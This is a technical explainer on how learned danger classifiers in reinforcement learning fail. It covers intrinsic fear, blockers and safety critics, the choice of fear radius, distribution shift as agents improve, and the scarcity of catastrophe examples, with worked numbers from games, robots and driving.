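# How learned danger classifiers fail: too few danger examples, forgetting, and shift as the agent improves

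## What a danger classifier is and how an agent uses it

A danger classifier is a learned model that estimates how likely an agent is to reach a catastrophe within the next few steps. The agent might be a walking robot, a program that plays a video game or a controller that doses insulin. A catastrophe is an outcome that the designers want the agent never to reach, such as a fall, a collision or dangerously low blood sugar. A danger state is a state from which a catastrophe can follow within a few steps. Designers often cannot list in advance every situation that leads to a catastrophe, but they can usually recognise a catastrophe once it has happened. The classifier can then learn from the agent's history what the last moments before a catastrophe look like.

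*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) presents a danger classifier for game-playing agents that kept returning to fatal mistakes. The algorithm, called intrinsic fear, is a simple and complete example of how an agent uses such a classifier, but following it requires some knowledge of reinforcement learning.

### The reinforcement learning behind it

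In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. At each step, it observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

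Lipton and colleagues built a toy game, Adventure Seeker, that has all of these parts and almost nothing else. A player stands on a hill that slopes upward to the right. The state is the player's position, a number between 0 and 1. Each episode, or run of the game, starts at a random position between 0.25 and 0.75. At each step the player moves 0.01 left or right, and the game then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, so about one step in six ends up going the wrong way. The reward at each step equals the position, so it is greater higher up the hill. A player who goes past 1 or below 0 falls off the hill, which is the catastrophe and ends the episode.

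Falling carries no penalty, but the player loses the reward from all the steps that would have followed. A good policy is simply to move right below some threshold and left above it, and the noise determines how much room to leave at the top. At position 0.98, a step to the right ends in a fall about 16 times in 100, and a step to the left about once in 740. Yet a standard agent keeps falling for as long as it trains.

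Reward alone is a poor guide here, since it is nearly at its maximum one step from the edge. What the agent needs is an estimate of value. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the value of a state as the reward the agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. Q-learning, the method that Lipton and colleagues used, estimates a value for each pair of state and action, written Q(s, a). After each step it moves the estimate towards a target:

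target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If the episode has ended, there is no next value, so the target is r alone. Murphy gives an example with three states in a row, a reward of 1 at the far end and γ of 0.9. Value spreads back one state per episode, so the last state gets a value of 1 in the first episode, the middle state gets 0.9 in the second, and the first state gets 0.81 in the third.

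With three states, the agent can keep its estimates in a table. A table can't list every position on a continuous hill or every possible camera image, so for these the agent uses a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that takes in a state and outputs a value for each action. These agents are called deep Q-networks, or DQNs. They usually take the action with the highest estimated value, but occasionally take a random one to keep exploring.

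A DQN stores its steps in a replay buffer and trains on random batches drawn from it. According to Murphy, this lets the network use each experience many times, and it makes training more stable because the examples in a batch do not all come from adjacent moments. Once the buffer is full, new experience overwrites the oldest.

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of what it learned earlier when training moves on to other data. ("Catastrophic" describes the loss, not a catastrophe in the agent's world.) Unlike a table, where changing one entry leaves the others alone, a network uses shared weights for all its predictions, so an update that improves the estimate for one state can spoil the estimate for another that no longer appears in the batches. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem as one of the main barriers to learning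 tasks in sequence, and *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) treats forgetting as a general property of learning algorithms, including those well outside reinforcement learning.

In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned four parking tasks one after another, starting with 500,000 steps of perpendicular parking. An agent that trained from a replay buffer kept its skill at perpendicular parking while the buffer held enough samples from that task. The buffer was full at one million steps. New samples then began to replace the perpendicular parking samples, and the agent forgot how to do the task.

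### The intrinsic fear algorithm

Intrinsic fear adds a second network to the DQN, a danger classifier that Lipton and colleagues call the fear model. It has the same architecture as the DQN except for the output layer, which in Adventure Seeker means one hidden layer of 128 units. It takes in a state and outputs the predicted probability that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. Lipton and colleagues set the fear radius to 5 for Adventure Seeker because a player there can get out of danger with only a few steps' notice.

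The algorithm leaves the DQN's replay buffer unchanged and adds a danger buffer and a safe buffer, which it uses only for the classifier. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the algorithm puts the states within the fear radius into the danger buffer and the earlier ones into the safe buffer. With a fear radius of 5, a player who falls at turn 60 contributes 5 danger states and 55 safe ones. If an episode is shorter than the fear radius, all of its states go into the danger buffer. While an episode is still running, the algorithm adds a state to the safe buffer only after the fear radius has passed without a catastrophe.

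After every turn, the classifier trains on a small batch, half from the danger buffer with the label 1 and half from the safe buffer with the label 0. This split stays the same however rarely the agent visits danger states. The state five steps before a fall gets the same label as the state one step before it. The same position can also appear in both buffers, because a player at 0.96 may fall in one episode and wander back down in another. For such positions, the classifier's output settles between 0 and 1.

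The prediction then enters the DQN's learning target:

target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

F(s′) is the predicted danger of the state the agent has just entered, and λ is the fear factor, which sets how much the prediction counts. Lipton and colleagues leave the discount factor out of this formula, although their standard target includes it. When a step ends the episode, the target is the reward minus the full fear factor.

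In Adventure Seeker the fear factor is 40, while the reward for a single step is never more than 1. Suppose a player at 0.96 can move right to about 0.97, where the classifier outputs 0.5, or left to about 0.95, where it outputs 0.3. The penalty is 20 for moving right and 12 for moving left, and this difference of 8 in favour of retreat far outweighs the difference of about 0.02 in the next reward. Because the penalty is part of the target, the Q-estimates carry it back to earlier states, as they do reward, so the agent can learn to turn back before it reaches any state that the classifier flags.

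The fear factor rises linearly from 0 to its full value over a set number of steps. In Adventure Seeker this takes 1,000 steps, so the factor is 10 after 250 steps and 20 after 500. Lipton and colleagues report that training with large fear factors was more stable this way. A likely reason is that a new classifier has seen few falls or none, so its early output is close to noise. The paper's pseudocode applies the rising factor only to steps that end an episode and the full factor to all others, whereas the text describes a gradual phase-in without that exception.

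Subtracting a penalty changes what the agent maximises, so it could produce a safe agent that is bad at its task. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this harm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best possible policy is in the danger zone at most a share ε of the time, the best policy under the penalty loses at most λ · ε in average reward. With a fear factor λ of 40 and ε of 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04 per step. With ε of 0.01, it could be as much as 0.4, which is a lot when the reward at the top of the hill is 1. The limit is reassuring when the best behaviour stays well clear of danger, but less so in Adventure Seeker, where the best behaviour is to stand fairly close to the edge.

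The classifier recomputes its penalty at every update and has its own store of danger states, separate from the replay buffer. A large negative reward for the fall itself would be simpler, but that reward is stored in the replay buffer and stops having any effect once newer experience replaces the fall.

### Penalty, blocker and safety critic

Intrinsic fear uses the classifier's prediction as a penalty, which affects the agent's behavior only through learning. The agent can still enter a state that the classifier flags, but the penalty lowers the estimated value of doing so, and the policy changes over many updates.

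Recent work has kept this approach and varied where the fear comes from. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent a small memory of dangerous sequences, supplied from outside. The negative reward grows as the agent's latest few states come closer to a remembered sequence, so the agent can learn to avoid a danger without dying first. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues for a soft limit on fear. Its driving agent has to keep its average fear below a set level, but it can still take an action that causes fear in the moment.

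A blocker forbids actions. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours and stepped in whenever it was about to do something catastrophic. The person replaced the agent's action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for the attempt. Each state and proposed action was recorded with a label for whether the person had intervened. A neural network learned from this data to imitate the person's decisions, then took over the person's role permanently. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent then learned the game without causing any catastrophes. Agents that were penalized but not blocked never stopped causing them.

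A blocker takes both a state and an action as input, while the intrinsic fear classifier of Lipton and colleagues takes only a state. A blocker must also act at the last moment, so it works only if a correction at that point can still prevent the catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues therefore chose catastrophes that a correction just beforehand would always avert. They point out that losing a point in Pong is different, since the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier.

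The remaining use puts the prediction in a safety critic, which estimates the probability of failure at any later time. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trains its critic as in Q-learning, with failure in place of reward. The estimate is 1 for a failed state. For any other state and action, it is the expected estimate one step later, multiplied by a discount factor. If failure is certain and the discount is 0.9, the estimate is 0.9 one step before the failure, 0.59 five steps before and 0.53 six steps before. A danger classifier with a fear radius of 5 would label the state five steps before failure 1 and the state six steps before 0. The critic's estimates have no such jump, but the critic learns from them, and Murphy warns that a network trained this way can become unstable because its targets change whenever the network does. Srinivasan and colleagues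 use a common remedy, which is to compute the targets with a delayed copy of the network.

Their agent draws several candidate actions, discards those whose risk the critic estimates to be above a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If none remain, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk. Raising the threshold lets the agent take more risk. In one of their test worlds, a narrow bridge runs between two pits of lava, and a longer route goes around them. The agent took the longer route at a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2.

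Filters of this sort are common in robotics work from late 2026, but they differ in what happens after a warning. In *FAITH* (2026), the policy learns from reward alone and leaves safety to the filter. *SEVI* (2026) pairs its critic with a separate recovery policy and sets its risk thresholds beforehand using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) changes the proposed action of a simulated four-legged robot by the smallest amount that satisfies the critic. Although it is called a critic, this model is trained as a danger classifier with its output reversed. It learns from 0/1 labels for whether the robot will stay up over a fixed number of coming steps, and it predicts the probability that it will.

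An agent can also use one prediction for two of these jobs. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated diabetes patients by predicting the near-term risk of each possible insulin dose. The method needs a prediction for each dose because two doses given at the same glucose reading can carry very different risks. During training, it subtracts the predicted risk from the reward. When choosing a dose, it rules out every dose whose predicted risk is above a limit, and if none remain, it picks the one with the lowest predicted risk. The method kept blood glucose in the target range 82.0% of the time for adults and 71.6% for adolescents, the highest figures among the controllers compared.

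The consequences of a classifier's mistake depend on how the agent uses it. When a blocker or filter passes a dangerous state as safe, the action goes ahead at once. When the classifier sets a penalty instead, the same false negative removes some of the deterrent, but the agent may still keep away because neighbouring states look bad enough. False alarms are harmful in both cases, but with a filter they are also hard to discover, because the agent never carries out the action that would have shown it was harmless.

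### How the classifier changes its own training data

A danger classifier influences the data it later trains on, unlike an ordinary classifier such as one that sorts photographs. Its predictions change the policy, the policy determines which states the agent visits, and the classifier then trains again on those states.

Saunders and colleagues wrote that their blocker's task is not standard classification, because the mix of states and actions shifts as the agent learns. Lipton and colleagues address this shift in an appendix. Each new version of their classifier learns from states that the agent visited under the previous version, but then has to classify the states that the agent visits under the new one. Their bound on the harm from classifier errors therefore needs an extra term, which grows with the difference between those two sets of visits. The term is small if the policy changes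 slowly, but the algorithm does not ensure that it does.

In Adventure Seeker, the player might often fall off the hill early on, filling the danger buffer. The classifier would learn that positions near 1 are dangerous, and the penalty would keep the player lower down. Falls, and therefore new danger states, would then be rare. If it had seen too few falls by then, for instance many on the right but hardly any on the left, the agent's good behaviour would keep the classifier from seeing more.

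A predictor that trains on whatever the agent currently produces also forgets old failures, according to Ju and colleagues. As the policy improves, the data contain more safe samples, and the predictor fits the current stage of training. Their system and intrinsic fear both use separate buffers to keep the old failures in the training batches.

Stored examples, however, come from earlier versions of the agent. A position of 0.95 went into the danger buffer because an early agent tended to keep going right from there, which gave it a better than even chance of falling within five steps. A later agent that turns left at 0.95 has almost no chance of falling, but the classifier still applies a label based on the early agent's behavior. In a richer environment than a one-dimensional hill, the improved agent will also reach places that no earlier version saw, and the classifier will have no safe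 or dangerous examples from them.

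## Choosing how many steps before a catastrophe count as danger

The fear radius is the number of steps before a catastrophe that count as danger when training the classifier. If it is too short, the classifier raises the alarm too late to prevent the catastrophe. If it is too long, ordinary states are also labelled as dangerous, and the agent becomes too cautious to do its task.

A car approaching an obstacle shows both limits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to explain dead ends, which are states from which a catastrophe follows whatever the agent does. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, needs 25 metres to stop, and has a controller that acts ten times a second. If it never brakes, it covers 2 metres per step, so the last 12 states before the crash are dead ends. With a fear radius of 5,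 the classifier learns to treat only the final 10 metres as dangerous, and by then the car can't stop in time. With a radius of 20, the danger zone covers all the dead ends but also the states 26 to 40 metres away, where braking still works. With a radius of 100, it covers everything within 200 metres of an obstacle, and an agent that avoids all those states can hardly drive down a street.

The radius therefore has to be longer than the run of dead ends before a catastrophe, the states from which the agent can no longer avoid it. The longest useful radius depends on the task and on how well the agent was behaving when it produced the labels.

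### The definition of danger and the label

Lipton and colleagues define a danger state as one from which some sequence of fewer than k steps leads to a catastrophe, where k is the fear radius. For environments with randomness, they instead compare k with the lowest average number of steps in which some behaviour would reach a catastrophe. The definition does not depend on how the agent itself tends to behave.

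Their algorithm has no map of the environment from which to compute such distances, so it follows a different rule. It labels the last k states before a catastrophe that actually happened. (The paper's pseudocode stores one state more than the text describes.)

The definition and the algorithm's labels can disagree completely. In Adventure Seeker, a game in which a player stands on a hill with a drop at the top, a player who always moves right from position 0.96 falls after just under five steps on average, so 0.96 meets the definition of a danger state when the radius is 5. A player who turns back at 0.95 also visits 0.96 quite often, but falls within the next five steps in far fewer than one visit in a hundred, so the algorithm labels nearly all of those visits safe.

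In an environment without randomness, the label can differ from the definition only by missing dangerous states. Every state in the danger buffer led to a catastrophe within the radius, so a short route from it to a catastrophe exists. But the buffer omits dangerous states that the agent passed through without an accident. The label therefore measures danger under the agent's past behaviour. Designers often want this, since a skilled driver need not fear every mountain road, but it means that a clumsy agent and a skilled one will train different classifiers in the same environment.

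Zhang and colleagues describe a beginner who drives off a narrow road several times and concludes that narrow roads are very dangerous. The beginner then avoids them and never gets the experience that would correct the mistake. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the same problem in safety critics. If the data include runs by a random early policy, a cautious action can look unsafe only because reckless actions came after it. They reduce this pessimism by training the critic on runs in which it already restricts the agent's actions.

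### The Cart-Pole runs

Lipton and colleagues ran into the problem of a short radius in Cart-Pole, a standard test in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A catastrophe occurs when the pole falls or the cart runs off the screen. Until then, the agent earns a reward of 1 per step.

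Lipton and colleagues first gave the classifier a short radius. Some agents survived for millions of steps, while others kept failing. Examining the classifiers' outputs by hand, they found that in the bad runs the output rose above zero for exactly the last five moves before a catastrophe, when the agent could no longer save the pole. In the better runs, the classifier often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5.

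They suspected that a gradual rise from mild danger to certain danger gives the agent a richer signal. This is plausible because a penalty that stays at zero until the pole is past saving, and is then large whatever the agent does, hardly distinguishes a good push from a bad one. If the classifier instead outputs 0.2 for a slight tilt and 0.4 for a larger one, a push that straightens the pole immediately reduces the penalty.

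Lipton and colleagues then set the radius to 20 steps and report that agents with intrinsic fear far outperformed standard DQNs. They do not report a controlled comparison of 5 steps with 20. The radius also can't explain the difference between the good runs and the bad ones, because both came from the early trials with a short radius. Good balancing might even have caused the graded outputs. An agent that often recovers from a tilt puts similar states into both the danger buffer and the safe buffer, which is enough to produce intermediate outputs.

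Lipton and colleagues also tried doing without a danger zone, instead training the DQN more often on the catastrophes themselves. This did not improve on the standard DQN, and they concluded that the zone seems necessary.

The other evidence comes from three Atari games, in which Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe and always used a radius of 5. In Seaquest, the player dies by hitting a fish or by running out of oxygen underwater. Intrinsic fear raised the score there but left the death rate about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been trading lives for points. The radius may also have contributed, since five steps could be enough to dodge a fish but too few to surface for air. They did not count the two kinds of death separately, so the results don't show whether either explanation is right.

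### Comparing radii on a walking robot

Ju and colleagues compared four versions of the classifier that guards their simulated four-legged robot, trained to look 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps ahead. The simulation runs at 50 steps per second, so the 50-step version predicted whether the robot would still be up one second later.

All the versions learned on flat ground. Ju and colleagues tested them on flat and uneven ground, doubling the strength of the random shoves and varying their frequency. In a separate test, they added large random errors to the robot's actions. They repeated the training with five random seeds and plotted how often the robot completed its run and how much reward it earned.

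Every version kept the robot upright more often than using no classifier. The one-step version fell behind the others as the disturbances grew stronger because it could not predict a fall that took several steps to develop. The 25-step version had the best or nearly the best success rate in most conditions. The 50-step version intervened too much and earned less reward than the 25-step version. In some conditions it also had a lower success rate, possibly because the repeated corrections kept the robot from recovering its balance.

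Ju and colleagues attribute the long horizon's weakness to noisier labels and overfitting. Whether a robot falls within a second depends partly on shoves that have not happened yet, so two nearly identical states can have opposite labels. The classifier then fits the details of the flat training ground and overestimates the danger elsewhere.

The best horizon may therefore shrink when the agent moves to unfamiliar conditions, even if a long one worked well in training. However, the comparison covers only one robot and a classifier that acts as a filter. A classifier that sets a penalty might work with a longer horizon, because it does not override individual actions. Ju and colleagues list a horizon of 5 in their table of settings but recommend 25 in the text, so there is some doubt about which one produced their main results.

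The 25-step radius is useful for another system only if its designers convert it into time. On this robot, 25 steps take half a second. Standard Cart-Pole also runs at 0.02 seconds per step, so the 20-step radius that Lipton and colleagues chose is 0.4 seconds. Both are balancing tasks, and a corrective movement takes about as long in each. A driving agent that takes several seconds to brake would need a much longer radius.

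Ju and colleagues also compared their classifier with SafeFall, a fall predictor for humanoid robots. SafeFall treats the first two thirds of a failed run as safe, the last 100 milliseconds (five steps at 50 steps per second) as unsafe, and the stretch in between as ambiguous. Its output dropped abruptly from safe to unsafe just before the fall, the same pattern Lipton and colleagues saw in their bad Cart-Pole runs.

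On flat ground, SafeFall gave its first correct warning 12 steps before a fall on average, and the classifier of Ju and colleagues gave its own 30 steps before. On uneven ground the figures were 17 and 25. The earlier warnings came with more false alarms: on flat ground, 7.4% against 1.6%. SafeFall in turn passed more unsafe episodes as safe, 16.8% against 8.0%. (Ju and colleagues call these misses false positives, the reverse of the usual name.)

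The comparison is suggestive at best. The labels are only one possible cause, because the two predictors also differ in their training objective and in whether they combine several networks. The error rates are also hard to reconcile with the overall accuracy of about 62% that the paper reports for both predictors on flat ground. A predictor that misses 8.0% of unsafe episodes and raises false alarms on 7.4% of safe ones should have an accuracy above 90%.

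### What a wide danger zone costs

A long radius can reduce reward even when the classifier is perfect. Lipton and colleagues proved that this loss is at most λ · ε per step, where λ is the fear factor and ε is the share of steps that the best policy spends in the danger zone.

The policy with the highest true reward is penalized by at most λ on a share ε of its steps, so the penalty lowers its score by at most λ · ε. The policy that is best under the penalty must score at least as high as this policy when the penalty is included. Removing the penalty can only raise the second policy's score, so its true reward is also within λ · ε of the best possible.

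A longer radius widens the danger zone, so the best policy spends more time inside it. This increases ε and weakens the guarantee.

The guarantee is useful only if the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. In Adventure Seeker, with a radius of 5, the zone at the top of the hill covers roughly the positions above 0.96. The best turning point depends on the discount factor, but it lies close to that zone. Noise moves a player who turns back at 0.95 a little above and below that point, and a rough calculation from the game's rules puts the player above 0.96 on about a fifth of steps. Multiplying this fraction, ε, by the fear factor of 40 gives a permitted loss of 8 per step. If the player turns back at 0.94, ε is about 0.05 and the permitted loss is 2. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for this game, because the reward for a step is never more than 1.

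The actual loss can still be small. A player who turns back at 0.92 enters the danger zone on only about one step in a thousand, and gives up just 0.03 in reward per step compared with one who hovers around 0.95, because the reward changes slowly near the edge. With a radius of 20, the danger zone would begin at about 0.81. To stay equally clear of it, the player would have to turn back at about 0.77 and give up 0.18 per step.

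In other tasks, the best behaviour is close to danger. Lipton and colleagues describe a robot barber that earns more reward for a closer shave, where the best shave is right next to a cut, and a vehicle that earns more for going faster. In such tasks, designers cannot choose a radius that keeps the best behaviour out of the danger zone and still gives enough warning. They have to accept some loss of reward, lower the fear factor, or use a label that separates slight danger from severe danger.

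The theorem also assumes a perfect classifier, and an agent that overestimates danger can lose nearly all its reward. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) shows this in Island Navigation, a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. A standard DQN received a heavy penalty for each early fall into the water and came to assign low values to every cell, whether or not it was near water. It then moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode ended. Adding each cell's distance to the nearest water to the agent's input let the agent tell risky cells from safe ones and reach the goal. The experiment used no danger classifier, but one whose radius covered the whole island would also remove the distinction between risky and safe cells.

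### Alternatives to a hard cut-off

A fixed radius draws a sharp line between danger and safety. Several methods soften this boundary, and some do away with it.

The smallest change is to keep the same radius but give less weight to states further from the fall. Ju and colleagues multiply an unsafe example's weight by 0.95 for every step between the state and the fall, so the weight is 0.60 at 10 steps, 0.28 at 25 and 0.08 at 50. If a posture occurs equally often 25 steps before a fall and during safe walking, the classifier learns to estimate its danger at about 0.22, compared with 0.5 under equal weights. Its output therefore rises gradually as a fall approaches. With a 50-step radius, the classifier was still over-cautious despite the discount.

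*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a failure detector for robot arms on camera images, which are labeled using only whether each run succeeded or failed. Every image from a successful run gets the label 0, and the labels in a failed run rise in a straight line from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last. Nobody has to choose how many steps before a failure count as danger, or mark the moment when things went wrong.

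On a set of simulated household tasks, Liu and colleagues compared these labels with simply labelling every image in a failed run as 1. The rising labels increased a measure of accuracy that rewards early alarms from 0.465 to 0.671. On average, the first alarm came 45% of the way through a failed run with the rising labels and 95% with the simpler ones, counting missed failures as 100%. A likely reason is that the early images of failed and successful runs look alike. If half of these images are labelled 1, the detector gives high scores to ordinary scenes, so the alarm threshold has to be high.

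A second detector that Liu and colleagues tested also raised its alarms earlier with the rising labels, but its ordinary balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failed runs and on successful runs, fell from 0.797 to 0.687. The labels rise with time in a failed run, regardless of how much danger there is. In a failed run of 535 steps, step 100 gets the label 0.19 whether the robot has just knocked over a cup or is still doing everything right. If an agent walked safely for an hour and then fell within half a second, nearly all of the rise would be unrelated to danger.

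A safety critic uses a discount factor instead of a radius to limit how far back the signal from a failure travels. If a state leads to certain failure, the critic's estimate halves about every 7 steps back from the failure with a discount of 0.9, and about every 69 steps with 0.99.

When the critic acts as a filter, the alarm threshold matters as much as the discount. Suppose failure is certain unless the agent changes course. At a discount of 0.9, a threshold of 0.2 triggers the filter up to 15 steps before the failure, and a threshold of 0.05 triggers it up to 28 steps before. Raising the discount to 0.95 roughly doubles both distances. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore tune the threshold and discount together in a practice environment where failures are acceptable, since experimenting on the real task would be unsafe.

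A drawback of the critic's soft boundary is that it combines how likely a failure is and how soon it will come into a single number. At a discount of 0.9, a state with a 50% chance of failing at the next step gets an estimate of 0.45, and a state that is certain to fail in exactly eight steps gets 0.43. The first may need an immediate correction, while the second leaves time to plan one.

Mani and colleagues train a network to predict how many steps remain before a failure. After each episode, they label every state with the number of steps until the next failure. If an episode has no failure, its states get the maximum number of steps as their label. The network learns to output a probability for each range of four steps, up to 40 steps in most of their tasks and 80 in two navigation tasks. The agent receives the whole distribution as part of its input and learns how cautious to be at each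 distance from failure.

In a driving simulator, adding this input to a standard constrained learning method raised the success rate from 9% to 47% and reduced the total cost of collisions during training from 2,715 to 1,997, although the results varied considerably between runs. When Mani and colleagues increased the maximum distance, performance improved up to about 50 steps, then levelled off and declined slightly. They think this may be because the longer distribution makes the agent's input larger.

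This decline is much gentler than the walking robot's, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. The form of the label could explain the difference. Extending a fixed radius from 25 to 50 steps changes the label of every state between 25 and 50 steps from failure from safe to dangerous, whereas extending a distribution keeps the nearer labels and distinguishes among states that previously all counted as far from failure.

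The method still looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so it can miss more distant dangers, as Mani and colleagues acknowledge. At the start of a long one-way track that ends in disaster, the agent is already in serious trouble, but the network rates the state as safe because the disaster is many steps away. Any fixed fear radius has the same problem. The labels also still depend on the agent's own actions, so a clumsy agent's states appear closer to failure than they would if it acted better.

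**Credit learned from labels on whole runs.** Sometimes people can label a whole run as unacceptable but can't say at which step the catastrophe occurred. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) trains a network to divide responsibility for the label among the steps. For each step, the network outputs a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable. If a run of four steps has the factors 1, 0.98, 0.5 and 0.99, the product is 0.49, and the third step accounts for nearly all of the drop from 1. The network learns by matching the product to the labels, and the agent then learns to avoid steps with low factors.

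The method kept the average cost below the hidden limit in all eight simulated control tasks, without the designers setting a radius. It used between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled runs per task. A simpler method with the same information used 6,000 or 12,000 and exceeded the limit in five of the tasks.

For early warning, though, it matters which steps get the blame. Low and colleagues found that blame typically peaks near the step where the run crosses the limit. In their tasks, small costs add up until the total is too high, so an agent can respond by doing less of whatever is costly. But if a robot falls and the blame peaks at the moment of the fall, the agent learns little about the stumble that caused it, much as it would with a very short fear radius. Low and colleagues did not test how far ahead their factors give warning.

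The most ambitious alternative is to learn where escape becomes impossible. The fear radius and an ordinary safety critic both reflect how the agent tends to behave. Zhang and colleagues instead train a separate recovery policy, whose only goal is to avoid failure, and have the critic estimate the risk of failure if that policy were in control. In the example of the beginner on the narrow road, the recovery policy is an expert in the passenger seat who can take over just before the car leaves the road. A state is then dangerous only if the expert could not keep the car on the road.

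With a perfect recovery policy and no randomness, every state outside the dead ends has a risk of exactly 0. If a catastrophe always follows within H steps of entering a dead end, and the critic's discount factor is γ, then the risk in a dead end is at least γ^(H − 1), because the failure is discounted over at most H − 1 steps. Zhang and colleagues prove that a filter with its threshold at γ^H will keep the agent out of all dead ends. With γ = 0.95 and H = 25, the threshold is 0.28. The filter leaves every other state open, so the agent can explore as widely as safety allows, and its early mistakes don't make it timid.

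The difficulty now lies with the recovery policy, which Zhang and colleagues train in advance on stored safe and unsafe runs. Those runs limit how good it can be. If it has never learned how to save a skidding car, the critic will treat every skid as a dead end. The proof also fails when outcomes are partly random. In Adventure Seeker, noise occasionally pushes a player near the top over the drop even when the player steps left. That position is neither a dead end nor entirely safe, so the designers must again decide how much risk counts as danger.

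## Getting enough examples of danger

Every labelling rule needs examples of catastrophes, or at least near misses. An untrained agent produces plenty of both, but new examples become rarer and harder to collect as the agent improves.

### What an example costs

Saunders and colleagues worked out this price for their Atari blocker, which learned from a person's interventions. The person has to look at every observation, dangerous or not, so the total time is:

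labelling time = seconds per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a catastrophe meant the agent moving its paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. The agent attempted this about once in 166 observations, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, and the blocker needed 120 attempts to train on. Collecting those examples therefore took about 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds of the person's time, or 4.4 hours.

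After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, and it then attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If Saunders and colleagues had started with an agent this good, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of nonstop watching. Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, which they think is the fastest a person could label, the job would take two weeks.

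Pong needs few examples because its catastrophe is simple. For a harder case, Saunders and colleagues consider Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, and suppose that walking off a ledge counts as a catastrophe. Agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames. An agent that learned faster would reach the rooms sooner but would also stop falling sooner, so, as Saunders and colleagues point out, faster learning can increase the labelling time.

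Intrinsic fear doesn't need a person to watch the agent, but the agent must have real accidents to supply the danger states. In a video game, 120 accidents do no harm, but 120 falls could wreck a walking robot. A longer fear radius labels more states from each accident as dangerous, but it doesn't reduce the number of accidents needed, because five states from the same fall are nearly the same example.

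### The curse of rarity

Rare events would be hard to learn from even if labels were free. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the few informative examples get lost among the ordinary ones, and that this holds back every part of a self-driving car that relies on deep learning.

When a neural network trains on a batch of examples, each example pushes each weight up or down, and the weight moves in the direction of the average push. Liu and Feng consider the case where the pushes from ordinary examples are random and cancel out on average, so only the rare examples indicate which way the weight should move.

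In a simplified case, each training example pushes a single weight up or down by 1. Ordinary examples push up or down with equal probability, danger examples always push up, and one example in 10,000 is a danger example. In a million examples, about 100 danger examples push the weight up by a total of 100. The ordinary examples do not cancel exactly, and typically leave a net push of around 1,000 in one direction or the other, ten times as large as the push from the danger examples.

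If training ignored the ordinary examples, the signal would still be 100, but the noise would be only about 10, from chance variation in the number of danger examples. The noise would be 100 times smaller, so its variance, the square of its typical size, would be 10,000 times smaller. The factor of 10,000 is 1 divided by the share of danger examples. Liu and Feng prove that the variance differs by at least this factor if the ordinary pushes average out to zero and are about as large as the rare ones. With the ordinary examples included, the signal in this case would match the noise only after 100 million examples.

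A danger classifier meets these conditions only loosely. It also has to learn to recognise safe states, so ordinary states give it useful information, and once it recognises them as safe, they change it only slightly. The exact factor does not carry over, but the shortage of danger examples does. The Pong blocker trained on batches of 400 observations. If one observation in 166 is a catastrophe, a random batch contains 2.4 catastrophes on average, but if one in 100,000 is, about 249 out of 250 batches contain none.

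Designers can balance the safe and dangerous examples in each training batch, as intrinsic fear does. Liu and Feng say that rebalancing and similar methods usually cope with ratios of safe to dangerous examples below 1,000 to 1, whereas the ratio in safety-critical driving tasks often exceeds a million to 1. The imbalance also grows as the cars become safer. An earlier version of their paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), gives a rate of about one fatal accident per 100 million miles for a car that drives as safely as a person.

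Liu and Feng's first remedy is to train only on the informative events. These should include near misses as well as crashes, because learning requires both outcomes. The training data should leave out the uneventful early part of a drive that ended in a crash. For a danger classifier, this suggests that the most useful safe examples are those that closely resemble dangerous ones, and that after the first hundred or so states from an empty road, more of them add little.

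### The number of examples and the kinds they cover

A large collection of catastrophes can still lack an entire kind. Suppose a walking robot usually falls by tripping, but one fall in 100 is a slip on a wet floor. The chance that the first 50 falls include no slips is 0.99^50, or about 60%. After 120 falls, the number of examples that sufficed in Pong, the chance is still 30%. It takes about 300 falls to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one slip, and about 2,000 to collect 20 of them on average. If there are ten kinds of fall this rare, about six will be missing after 50 falls.

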